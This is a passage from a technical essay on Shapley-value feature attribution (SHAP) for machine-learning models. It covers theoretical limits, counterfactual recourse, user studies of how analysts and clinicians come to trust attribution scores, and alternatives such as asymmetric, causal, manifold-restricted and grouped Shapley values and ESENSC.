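There is also a condition under which the scores do describe local behavior. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider smooth models whose features all lie between 0 and 1, and a single baseline $x'$. They show that if a method satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy property, and doesn't respond too violently to small changes in the model, then its scores are

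$$\phi_j=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}\,(x_j-x'_j)+r_j,\qquad \lVert r\rVert\le\frac{L\,d}{2}\,M.$$

The first term is the slope at the input times the distance from the baseline. The remainder $r$ depends on the model's largest curvature anywhere in the range ($M$), the number of features ($d$) and how strongly the scores respond to changes in the model ($L$). If the model is linear, $M$ is zero and the remainder disappears. In Kumar and colleagues' example with a baseline of 0, the person at $x=1$ scores $2-1=1$. The slope there is zero, so the score is all remainder.

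This bound helps an analyst who already knows the model is nearly linear, but an analyst can't learn the curvature from the scores. The bound is also of little use for the common networks made of flat pieces joined at sharp bends. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend their analysis to these networks by smoothing the bends slightly, but the less they smooth, the larger the curvature becomes.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, address the objection by asking how simple a model has to be for an explanation of it to be informative. They start with all the models in a class that agree with the prediction and check how much an explanation narrows that set. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is how well the models in a set can fit random labels. An explanation is informative if it strictly lowers the set's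 Rademacher complexity.

By this measure, marginal SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can isolate any number of other people in tiny regions and rate them arbitrarily, without changing its outputs for the inputs that affect the scores. The result also holds for additive models made of deep trees, even though SHAP recovers each component's contribution exactly.

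The scores become informative once the trees have a maximum depth. The proof uses efficiency, which lets us calculate the average output from the scores and the prediction. Knowing the average rules out some shallow trees, but the applicant still can't tell from it whether to raise or lower an input. Gradients are also uninformative for differentiable models in general, and become informative if the slopes are limited in size and can't change too quickly.

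A feature that the model ignores always has a marginal score of zero, so a nonzero score proves that the model uses the feature somewhere. An auditor who finds a nonzero score for the hospital's label has therefore learned something important. Günther and colleagues go too far when they conclude that current explanations of single predictions are "meaningless" unless a developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. The complexity measure doesn't capture what the auditor learned, because the trees that use the hospital's label can fit random labels just as well as before.

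Worst-case sensitivity has the same limitation. Suppose the auditor only wants to know whether the model uses the label at all. A rule that flags a model whenever the label's score isn't zero never flags a model that ignores the label, so its specificity is 1. Its worst-case sensitivity is 0, because the label's score is zero for some models that use it, such as the rising model with a rating of 600 elsewhere. The two add up to 1, the same as for guessing, but most auditors would prefer this rule to guessing.

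I think the objection fails for recourse. The models in the table are ordinary, and so is a parabola. Anyone relying on the scores has to know that the actual model isn't like these, and the practical way to find out is to run it on inputs near the applicant's. Those runs already show whether a higher income would help.

Other defenders say that scores were never meant for this purpose. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) distinguishes attribution, which explains why one input's prediction deviates from a baseline, from estimating a feature's average effect on the outcome across a population. The distinction is correct, but it doesn't answer Bilodeau and colleagues, whose questions are also about a single input. Accepting this defense also means accepting that a score of −24 for debt accounts for part of the gap to the baseline but doesn't predict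 the effect of paying off debt.

The theorem also concerns the scores of one input at a time, whereas many analysts plot scores for many people. This makes a large difference in an additive model. On the parabola, people at 0.9, 1 and 1.1 get scores of 1.99, 2 and 1.99, so a plot would show the peak. Günther and colleagues similarly suggest that developers report explanations for a whole region around an input. Interactions make the plots harder to read, because people with the same income can get different scores for it. For a single applicant, comparing the model's outputs directly is a simpler way to get the same information, because the difference between two people's scores on the parabola equals the difference between their outputs.

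### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model on altered inputs to find out. To see whether a higher income would help the applicant who earns 65, an analyst can run the model on every whole-number income from 60 to 70, keeping any other features fixed. The eleven resulting ratings are enough to tell the three rows of the table apart.

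Answering questions about several features that change together takes more model runs, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for ten features. SHAP can require more. Exact marginal scores for ten features involve 1,024 coalitions, or about 100,000 runs with 100 rows of background data. With 30 features, an analyst would need shortcuts for either method.

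Direct querying can also mislead, because the model's output could change unexpectedly between two tested incomes. But the analyst can narrow the gaps by running the model at more incomes. More computation doesn't help the SHAP score distinguish the rising model from the falling one, because its exact value is +40 for both.

Testing the actual change is also safer than extrapolating from a slope. In another example from Vo and colleagues, an insurer predicts a customer's risk as $x^2$, so a customer with $x=5$ has a risk of 25. The insurer discloses the tangent to the curve at this point, which has a slope of 10. According to this line, lowering $x$ by 3 would reduce the risk by 30. The change costs the customer the equivalent of 27, so it looks worthwhile. But the risk actually falls by only 21, which leaves the customer 6 worse off, because the slope is accurate only for small changes.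 Vo and colleagues prove that a simplified model like this line can be safe for all customers, whatever their costs, only if it never overstates the gain from a change that lowers the prediction.

Vo and colleagues propose that decision makers recommend a specific change and state what the model would predict after it. The best-known form is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would lead to a better outcome. In a simulation with 100 people and a curved one-feature model, acting on LIME's explanation left 95% of them worse off. Acting on a local approximation with the correct slope and curvature left 49% worse off, and responding to a recommendation left nobody worse off. The simulation didn't include SHAP, which has no clear rule for how people should act on it.

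The setup guaranteed the perfect result for recommendations, because the simulated people knew the exact outcome and accepted a recommendation only if it benefited them. The recommendations in this test were random, so many may have been harmless but useless. A lender can also choose recommendations that serve its own interests. On German credit data, Vo and colleagues optimized the recommendations together with the lender's model to make its predictions more accurate. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, rose to 0.90 from at most 0.86 with standard counterfactuals, but the share of simulated applicants who followed the advice fell from 100% to 84%.

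By Günther and colleagues' measure, counterfactual explanations, like gradients, are uninformative for differentiable models in general. We learn little about the rest of the model from knowing one more output, but that output may be the only one that matters to an applicant.

The recommended change still has to be one the person can make. *Aumann-SHAP* mentions the concern that the nearest counterfactual may not correspond to any real action, and real actions often change several features at once. If the applicant rated 554 by the bank's linear model takes a new job that pays 10,000 dollars more, the higher income adds 20 points, but their time in the job drops from 2 years to 0, which subtracts 8. An analyst who changes only the income field would tell the applicant to expect a rating of 574, but the new job would bring it to 566.

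## Why do people trust the numbers?

The loan applicant's score of −24 for debt looks like a measurement. It is in rating points, and together with the other two scores it adds up to exactly the 6-point difference between this applicant and the average one. The analyst can also cite a theorem showing that only one set of scores satisfies the axioms. But scores calculated from the wrong data would have these properties too.

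Suppose the analyst loads the bank's background data with two columns swapped, so the average applicant appears to owe 5,000 dollars and have spent 20 years in the same job.

| Background data | Income | Debt | Years in job | Sum | Rating minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +30 | −24 | −12 | −6 | 554 − 560 |
| Two columns swapped | +30 | −69 | −72 | −111 | 554 − 665 |

The scores in the second row are also in rating points and sum exactly, and they are the only ones that satisfy the axioms for their value function. Yet the score for debt has nearly tripled, and the score for years in the job is six times as large. The efficiency axiom makes the scores add up whatever data the analyst uses, so the analyst can't use the sum to detect outdated records, a false assumption of independence, or strange model outputs for impossible inputs.

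Scores can add up exactly even when the software has estimated them poorly. KernelSHAP, as Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe it, fits the scores to a sample of coalitions while requiring the scores to add up to the full difference. If the sample is too small, the scores are imprecise but still have the correct total.

The reference prediction can also be hard to interpret because, as Kumar and colleagues note, the average prediction may not be an outcome anyone could get. If a bank approves half of its applicants, the average is 0.5, but each applicant is either approved (1) or rejected (0). The scores for an approved applicant then account for the difference between 0.5 and 1.

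### When the list matches intuition

People often judge a set of scores by whether the top features make sense to them. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) describes a meeting where this happened. Passi spent six months as a data scientist at a technology company, where colleagues had built two models to predict which customers would cancel a service. The better model had an accuracy of about 30%, meaning that roughly three in ten of the customers it flagged later cancelled.

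The team showed two business analysts the results and a list of features ranked by importance. Within minutes, both called the results "useful". During the hour-long meeting, accuracy came up only once and nobody looked at any customer accounts. When the team's director asked whether the results matched their intuition, one analyst replied, "Definitely! These are things we already focus on." The other asked why a feature he considered important was missing from the top ten. The project manager suggested that the business might already be focusing on it so much that it no longer predicted cancellations. The missing feature therefore didn't count against the model, even though the features that matched the analysts' intuition had counted in its favor.

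Kumar and colleagues cite this episode in their case against Shapley values, but the list came from the tree-based models' own importance weights. The episode is evidence of how people treat a ranked list, whatever formula produced it. The list also didn't settle the matter permanently, because four months later one of the two analysts told Passi and Jackson that the low accuracy had "shattered" his expectations.

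Medical researchers and doctors may trust an explanation because it agrees with what they already know. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*, a 2026 paper on diagnosing a thickened heart muscle, calls the agreement between its SHAP rankings and existing knowledge "reassuring". In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior doctor preferred one explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". Another said a plausible explanation would make them reconsider their own view.

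Checking scores against expert knowledge can catch crude errors, such as a hospital's label being ranked as the most important feature of an X-ray, but it is a weak test of the scores themselves. A loan officer shown the scores from the swapped columns would probably find it sensible that heavy debt and a short time in the job counted strongly against the applicant.

### What data scientists overlook

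Technical training doesn't prevent such mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave eleven data scientists a trained model, census data with deliberate flaws and a tool for explaining the model. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model, which is a sum of one-feature curves that the user can inspect directly. The researchers asked about the affected features and recorded who noticed the flaws.

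| Flaw in the data | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by the average, 38, for a tenth of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two separate features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Three different names for federal employment | 1 of 11 |

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Respondents leaned toward deploying the model even when the researchers showed them manipulated, nonsensical explanations, although those with more experience did so less. Everyone in the first group had a tool, so we can't tell from those results whether they would have noticed more without one.

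In a later preregistered experiment, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024, *Interpretability Gone Bad*) asked 119 machine-learning practitioners questions about a data set and a model. A control group worked without explanation tools. Participants who relied on static charts, from either SHAP or a generalized additive model, spent about a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Participants who used interactive tools also gave inaccurate answers, and they reported more effort.

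Kaur and colleagues argue that people looking at a chart settle for the first plausible answer. In one of their examples, a model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger on the Titanic would survive. Lowering the fare from about $53 to $10 reverses the prediction. Raising the age to 70 seems plausible too, since older passengers were less likely to survive, but it doesn't reverse the prediction because the passenger is in first class. In exploratory analyses, participants who were less confident and more skeptical tended to be more accurate.

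The 17% figure combines both kinds of static chart, so it doesn't measure the effect of SHAP alone. The curves of a generalized additive model are the model itself, so the Shapley value can't have caused any errors people made with those charts.

### Reading a score near zero as "no effect"

A similar misreading appears in published medical research. Liu and colleagues built a tool called Trial Pathfinder to find which eligibility rules a lung cancer trial could relax. The players are the rules, such as limits on laboratory test results. A coalition's value is the hazard ratio among patients in health records who meet its rules. The hazard ratio is the death rate with the treatment divided by the death rate without it, so lower is better. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* quotes Liu and colleagues' conclusion that Shapley values near zero belong to rules "that had no effect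 on the hazard ratio".

A score of 0 doesn't mean that a rule has no effect, because its effects can cancel out. Suppose a trial has two rules, A and B. The hazard ratio is 0.80 with neither rule, 0.90 with only A, 0.80 with only B and 0.70 with both. Rule A raises the ratio by 0.10 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.10 if it is added after B, so its Shapley score, the average of the two changes, is 0. Rule B scores −0.10. A researcher who kept B and dropped A because of its score would see the ratio rise from 0.70 to 0.80. This problem is simpler than the one in the impossibility theorem, which concerns inputs that vary continuously.

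The misreading may have done little harm in this case, because the researchers also measured the effect of relaxing the rules. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that relaxing them doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05.

*Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria* applies the method to nine trials of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. It repeats the claim about scores near zero but adds safeguards. The researchers recalculated the scores on 1,000 resampled data sets to get confidence intervals and computed the hazard ratio directly for the relaxed set of rules. In one of their two databases, relaxing the rules didn't raise the hazard ratio for any trial, although the estimates were imprecise.

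The larger problem was the data. In all nine original trials, the hazard ratio for disease progression or death was below 1, which favors the treatment. When the researchers imitated the trials with that database, applying the original rules as far as the records allowed, five of the nine ratios were above 1. For the CASTOR trial, the ratio was 0.39 originally and 1.08 in the records. Resampling the same records can show how precise a Shapley value is, but not whether the records reproduce the trial.

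### The fraud-analyst study

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether the choice of value function matters to people who use the scores to make decisions. Their 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews, about 100 each. Five participants were professional fraud analysts, and about two thirds of the 37 already knew about Shapley explanations. The cases came from five data sets covering card fraud, two kinds of credit, income and risks in pregnancy. Half of the models were logistic regressions and half were ensembles of decision trees.

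For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and the person's data. Except in the control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The researchers randomly varied which of eight versions of the Shapley value appeared, without telling participants, and kept the rest of the screen the same.

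The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The first two columns compare each version against no explanation, and the third compares it against the average explanation.

| How absent features are filled in | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Explanation rated clear |
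|---|---|---|---|
| With zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| With averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Evenly from a range of values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each feature drawn separately from the data | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| From similar cases with a different prediction (counterfactual) | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| From cases with predictions in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

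No version reliably improved accuracy. The conditional, counterfactual and average-baseline versions raised the odds of higher confidence by about half. At an odds ratio of 1.58, a participant who would otherwise feel strongly confident in 40% of cases would feel that way in 51%. No version clearly saved time, and the zero baseline made a typical review 16% longer.

Participants found the explanations clearest when the software drew each absent feature separately from the data. This version ignores every relationship between features, which makes the problem of unrealistic inputs worse than it is for marginal scores. People can therefore find an explanation clear even when its assumptions about the data are unsound. Standard technical measures of explanation quality didn't predict clarity or confidence. Participants were less confident when explanations concentrated the credit on a few features,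 although many researchers assume such explanations are easier to use.

The same people used all versions on the same screen, and the statistical model adjusted for case difficulty and participants' experience, so the study gives good evidence that the content of the scores affected confidence. But the paper's summary that explanations "consistently" increased confidence is too strong. Although all eight ratios are above 1, the one for marginal scores, which most SHAP software computes, has a 95% interval of roughly 0.87 to 1.42.

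The accuracy estimates are imprecise too. For conditional scores, the standard error implies an interval for the odds ratio from about 0.68 to 1.44. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with one could be between 73% and 85%. With only five professionals, the study also provides little evidence about fraud analysts.

The researchers trained neural networks to imitate slower, more exact calculations so that they could produce scores quickly. The networks' top feature matched that of the exact calculation 90% of the time for the zero baseline, but only 63% of the time for conditional scores and 53% for counterfactual ones. The last two versions raised confidence the most, but were the least accurately computed. The screen showed only four features, while the fraud data had 54, so participants usually couldn't see the scores add up to a total. The study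 therefore can't show whether an exact sum makes people trust the scores.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The worry is reasonable when confidence rises and accuracy doesn't. But to demonstrate the bias, they would have to show that explanations made people follow wrong predictions more often. Greater confidence could even be an improvement for someone who had been too unsure of correct decisions.

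### Studies that found benefits

Explanations improve decisions in some experiments. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures an explanation's value by how much more accurate people are with it than without it. All three types of explanation reliably helped people detect deception, but they could add little to people's existing ability to judge whether a text was positive or negative. Most of the potential benefit came from helping people use information in the features that the AI's prediction didn't give them. These results concern explanations in general, not Shapley's formula specifically, but they suggest why a chart of scores might help with one task and not another.

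*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applies this idea to SHAP by highlighting the features whose information people tend to miss in their own decisions. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't resolve SHAP's foundational problems.

For images, the choice of players seems to matter. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) scores geometric shapes instead of arbitrary patches. In its user study, 43 people guessed the class of an image from an explanation. They were right 89.7% of the time with this method, compared with 85.6% and 81.6% for two other SHAP variants, and they decided fastest with it. Grad-CAM, which highlights regions without using Shapley values, did slightly better at 91.7%, but participants preferred the shapes in 60.1% of trials. The study shows that people could recognize the object more easily from the shapes, but it does not show that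 they could tell when the model was wrong.

A 2026 review of medical studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, a more encouraging result than the fraud-analyst study's. But the effect wasn't universal, and individual clinicians often couldn't tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

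Many clinicians also say they like SHAP. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report based on SHAP "increases trust", and 9 would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. Heart specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* preferred SHAP to two alternatives but would rather have all three together. Clinicians' opinions matter because they won't use a tool they dislike, but these opinions don't measure the quality of decisions. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* notes this limitation of its own survey, in which five clinicians rated SHAP explanations favorably.

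Experts who judged explanations against the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, were more divided. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), one expert said that SHAP plots made the model understandable, while two thought the plots might mislead people. Others found them uninformative or too difficult. Some still saw a use for them, because the scores could help a customer see where to ask further questions. One said that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation".

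## Can a different value function or different axioms repair the scores?

Researchers have tried to repair the scores by changing the value function or the rule that divides it. Some add causal knowledge that neither the model nor the data contains, some exclude impossible inputs from the calculation, and some replace an axiom. A repair that keeps the efficiency axiom and uses the average prediction as the reference cannot change the score of +2 for the person at the top of the one-feature curve, because with a single feature there is nothing to reorder or group.

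### Putting causes before effects

The ordinary Shapley value gives every order of the features the same weight. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, let the analyst choose the weights:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\})-v(P_i(\pi))\bigr].$$

Here $\pi$ is an order of the features, $P_i(\pi)$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in it, and $w(\pi)$ is its weight. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. For any such weights, the scores satisfy efficiency, dummy and additivity. They generally violate symmetry, the axiom that forces a cause and its exact copy to share the credit.

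To compute asymmetric Shapley values from causal knowledge, the analyst gives zero weight to every feature order in which a known effect comes before its cause, and equal weight to the rest. The analyst doesn't need to know every causal relationship. In one study of a neural network that predicts from US census data who earns more than $50,000, the researchers assumed only that age, sex, race and native country come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Averaged over the data, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict later features that the network uses.

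An order can also express a judgment about fairness. Frye and colleagues (2019) apply the scores to a definition of discrimination under which a protected attribute may affect a decision only through features that the auditor accepts as legitimate. The two bank models each approved 80% of white and 20% of Black applicants, one by address and the other by repayment record, and the conditional score for race was −0.15 in both. An auditor who accepts repayment records but not addresses would add race after the repayment record in one model and before the address in the other. Race then scores 0 in the repayment model and −0.3 in the address model. These scores differ only because the auditor had already judged repayment records legitimate and addresses not.

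Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation, while Rozenfeld sees it as a strength, arguing that a method without explicit causal assumptions makes implicit ones. He is right that a stated order is better than a hidden one, since a reader can dispute it. But the scores alone don't reveal the order, so readers can dispute it only if it is reported with them.

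Asymmetric scores also use the conditional value function, so the analyst still has to estimate how the features depend on one another.

### Intervening on a cause

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all four axioms and change the value function to

$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

Janzing and colleagues apply the same expression to the numbers entered into a model. Heskes and colleagues instead intervene on the real-world features, so setting a cause also changes its effects.

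Their running example is bike rental. The season affects the temperature, and the temperature affects how many people rent bikes. Suppose a model ignores the season and predicts 100 more rentals for each degree above the yearly average of 15°C. On two days the temperature is 13°C, so the model predicts 200 fewer rentals than average for both. One day is in October, when 17°C is normal, and the other is in December, when 5°C is normal.

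If we know only that it is December, we expect 1,000 fewer rentals than average. Once we also know the temperature, we expect only 200 fewer than average. The asymmetric method always adds the season first, so the season scores −1,000 and the temperature +800. The causal method averages over both orders. The season adds −1,000 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it scores −500.

| Method | Season, October | Temperature, October | Season, December | Temperature, December |
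|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Asymmetric | +200 | −400 | −1,000 | +800 |
| Causal | +100 | −300 | −500 | +300 |

The marginal scores describe the model correctly but are the same for both days. The other two methods show that 13°C is cold for October and warm for December.

Heskes and colleagues also split each causal score into two parts. The direct effect is the change in the expected output when we set a feature without changing the distribution of the absent features. The indirect effect is the further change when setting the feature shifts that distribution. The temperature's +300 is entirely direct, and the season's −500 is entirely indirect because the model doesn't use the season.

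In this example, the conditional and causal value functions give the same scores, but they differ when the causal story is different. The next table shows how much credit a feature that the model ignores receives for its association with one that the model uses. "All" means the full change in the expected output when we learn the ignored feature first. All four causal stories can produce exactly the same data.

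| Causal story | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ignored feature causes the used one | Half | All | Half |
| The used feature causes the ignored one | Half | None | None |
| A third factor causes both | Half | Half | None |
| Each influences the other | Half | Half | Half |

The asymmetric method goes wrong in the third row. Suppose a genetic predisposition causes both obesity and sleep apnea, and a model predicts hours of sleep from apnea alone. If obesity doesn't affect apnea, it doesn't affect the prediction either, but the method still gives it half of the credit.

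Asymmetric scores can also change because of a causal link that has no effect. For example, suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features equals 1, and all four inputs are equally likely. When the output is 1, each feature scores 1/4. If the analyst specifies that the first feature comes before the second, the asymmetric scores become 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second, even though the features are still independent. The causal scores stay at 1/4.

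Using bike rental data from Washington, D.C., Heskes and colleagues compared two days in October and December 2012 with temperatures of about 13°C and predictions of 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal scores attributed the predictions mostly to temperature, asymmetric scores mostly to season, and causal scores to both. They consider the causal scores the most natural, citing psychological theories of how people assign causes, but leave testing this to future user studies.

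The software package by Jullum and colleagues offers both methods in R and Python. The user supplies a partial causal order and, for causal scores, states whether an unmeasured common cause explains the dependence within each group of unordered features. The user can't confirm these assumptions from the data. A user who is unsure can compute the scores under several plausible sets of assumptions, and a ranking that stays the same under all of them is more believable.

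Causal scores don't solve the problem of strange inputs. Setting the temperature to 13°C has no effect on the season, so the calculation includes 13-degree days in July.

### Keeping to realistic inputs

An experiment in the 2020 paper by Frye and colleagues shows why an analyst might want to exclude such inputs. The researchers generated data sets of 10,000 rows with 20 features. In 99% of the rows, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect these outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest scores to the first five features.

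The marginal scores failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Marginal scores mix values from different rows, which creates new outliers, and the model's outputs for these distort the scores. The conditional scores failed much less often, but the data were synthetic, so it was possible to sample from the exact conditional distributions, which can't be done with real data.

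Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, try to combine the advantages of both value functions. They overwrite features as the marginal function does but discard any resulting input outside a set $Z$ of realistic inputs:

$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\ X\in Z\bigr].$$

In practice, the analyst trains a second model to recognize realistic inputs. This is often easier than estimating a separate distribution for every coalition, but errors in the second model then affect the scores.

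The scores also depend on which inputs the analyst counts as realistic. The moving company has no female applicants who lift well. If the analyst excludes this combination, knowing that an applicant lifts well raises the expected output to 1, whereas the marginal function gives 0.9. Being male then adds nothing, whether it is added first or second, so it scores 0 and lifting well scores 0.5. If the analyst includes the combination because such a woman could apply tomorrow, being male scores 0.05 again. Excluding unrealistic inputs keeps irrelevant model behavior from affecting the scores, but here it also hides that the company would reject her.

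Taufiq and colleagues criticize conditional scores for giving credit to features the model ignores, but their method can do this too. When two features are always equal and the model uses only the first, the only realistic input with a second feature of 1 is (1, 1). Knowing that the second feature is 1 therefore raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, and both features score 1/4, the same scores the conditional function gives.

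No other restriction can avoid this. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ give the same output for every real input in this population, so a method that uses only those outputs must give both models the same scores. The first model ignores the second feature and the second model ignores the first, so if ignored features always scored zero, both features would score zero in both models. But efficiency requires the scores to add up to 1/2. An analyst must therefore give up efficiency, give up zero scores for ignored features, or let unrealistic inputs affect the scores.

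Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, give up efficiency for the prediction. They propose axioms for the value function itself and prove that only one function satisfies them. It multiplies the model's output by the probability density $p$ of the input, which measures how common such inputs are:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S,x'_{\bar S}).$$

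Unrealistic inputs now barely affect the scores. But the scores add up to a difference in the product of output and density, which is hard to interpret. If a model gives every applicant the same rating, features still get credit for making an applicant more typical than the baseline. Taufiq and colleagues give a worse case. Two independent features follow the standard normal distribution, and the model is $e^{x_1^2/2}$. Multiplying by the density cancels $x_1$ and leaves a function of $x_2$ alone, so all the credit goes to the feature that the model ignores.

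Estimating the conditional function more accurately is another option, but it can fail in ways that are easy to miss. Yeh and colleagues prove that a regression trained for this purpose reproduces the row-deletion procedure if it fits its training table perfectly, including the equal scores for rows with unique values. Limiting the regression's flexibility prevents this, but then the scores depend on the limit chosen.

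*Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the data follow a multivariate normal distribution and, by default, replaces absent features with their expected values. This is fast, but the model's output at the average input generally differs from its average output. On the one-feature curve, the output at the average input is 1 and the average output is 0, so the person at the peak would score +1 instead of +2.

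### Scoring groups of features

An analyst who can't separate the effects of related features can treat them as one player. In the product model, A scored 1/2 before B was copied and 2/3 afterward. If B and its copies form one group, A and the group score 1/2 each, however many copies there are.

Grouping also reduces the other problems. If the analyst reveals or hides each group as a whole and takes its hidden values from a single row, the features within it never form an impossible combination. Putting thirty features into ten groups reduces the number of coalitions from more than a billion to 1,024. If the groups are independent, the marginal and conditional scores agree.

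Real features rarely fall into such neat groups. Suppose an analyst groups features with a correlation above 0.7. Income and neighborhood wealth might each have a correlation of 0.75 with house value but only 0.3 with each other. The rule then puts house value with both of the others but keeps those two apart. Merging all three solves this, but in a data set where everything is somewhat related, the merging may continue until one group contains every feature, and that group's score is just the prediction minus the reference.

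The choice of groups also affects the scores of features outside them. If a model multiplies three independent features that each average zero, and its output is 1, each feature scores 1/3. Grouping the first two raises the third's score to 1/2. A lender could therefore raise or lower a sensitive feature's score by grouping the others, even when no features are correlated. Analysts should choose the groups before they see the scores.

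### ESENSC, a faster rule with different axioms

Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, replace Shapley's rule and keep the marginal value function. Their rule considers only what a feature adds when it comes first and when it comes last:

$$b_j=\tfrac12\Bigl(\bigl[v(\{j\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\bigl[v(N)-v(N\setminus\{j\})\bigr]\Bigr).$$

These averages may not add up to the total, so the rule divides the difference equally among the active features, those that change the value in at least one of the two positions. All other features get zero. In the quiz, Adam adds 5 if he comes first and 1 if he comes last, for an average of 3. Ben's average is 2 and Carl's is 0. These already add up to the total of 5, so the result is the same as the Shapley split.

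For $n$ features, the rule needs $2n+2$ coalition values instead of $2^n$, so 30 features require 62. In tests on California house prices with added random features, computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of features, up to 512. The scores were closer to exact SHAP scores than those from KernelSHAP and several other approximations. Exact scores for the neural network were feasible only with up to 16 features, half of them random noise, so the tests don't show how close the rule's scores are to exact ones when many features interact.

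For four or more features, ESENSC is the only rule that satisfies five axioms. Efficiency and dummy are the familiar ones. The others are:

- Restricted differential marginality: if the difference between what two active features add to each coalition stays the same from one game to another, so does the difference between their scores, provided that the same features are active in both games.
- Pairwise interaction splitting: if features interact only in pairs, each pair shares its joint contribution equally.
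- Information parsimony: the scores may depend on at most $2n+2$ coalition values.

Information parsimony limits how many coalition values are computed and is unrelated to fairness. Hiraki and colleagues show that the limit can't be lower, because the other four axioms already require $2n+2$ coalition values.

Since ESENSC also satisfies symmetry, Shapley's theorem implies that it violates additivity. Consider the model $x_1x_2x_3+x_4$ with independent features that average zero, and an input where all four equal 1. The Shapley value gives 1/3 to each of the first three features and 1 to the fourth. The ESENSC averages are 1/2 for each of the first three and 1 for the fourth, which sum to 2.5. The output is only 2, so ESENSC subtracts 0.125 from each feature. This leaves 0.375 for each of the first three and 0.875 for the fourth, which loses credit because of an interaction among the other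 three.

The rule can also give a score of zero to a feature that matters only in the middle of an order. One example is the model $x_1x_2(1-x_3)$ at the input (1, 1, 1), where each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The Shapley values are 1/6, 1/6 and −1/3, but ESENSC gives all three features zero. Adding $x_1$ first or last contributes nothing, although adding it after $x_2$ and before $x_3$ contributes 1. If the model also contains a tiny term such as $0.001x_1$, then $x_1$ becomes active and its score jumps from 0 to about 0.25. Hiraki and colleagues acknowledge that the rule isn't continuous and may underrepresent some interactions.

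ESENSC therefore addresses the amount of computation Shapley values require more than their meaning. It still uses the marginal function's unrealistic inputs, and its scores are identical to SHAP's for models without interactions.

### Models with several outputs

Some models predict several things at once, such as a patient's age and metabolic risk from the same blood test. In *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove that any rule satisfying all four classical axioms for lists of outputs must calculate the scores for each output separately. Such a rule can't give us a single explanation that takes the relationship between the outputs into account.

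The argument is similar to the one for the quiz. Suppose a game yields 4 units of the first output and none of the second if Adam or Ben is present. By symmetry Adam and Ben get the same pair of scores, and by efficiency the two pairs add up to (4, 0), so each gets (2, 0). Carl gets (0, 0). No credit can move from one output to the other. Every game is a combination of simple games like this one, so additivity extends the result to all games.

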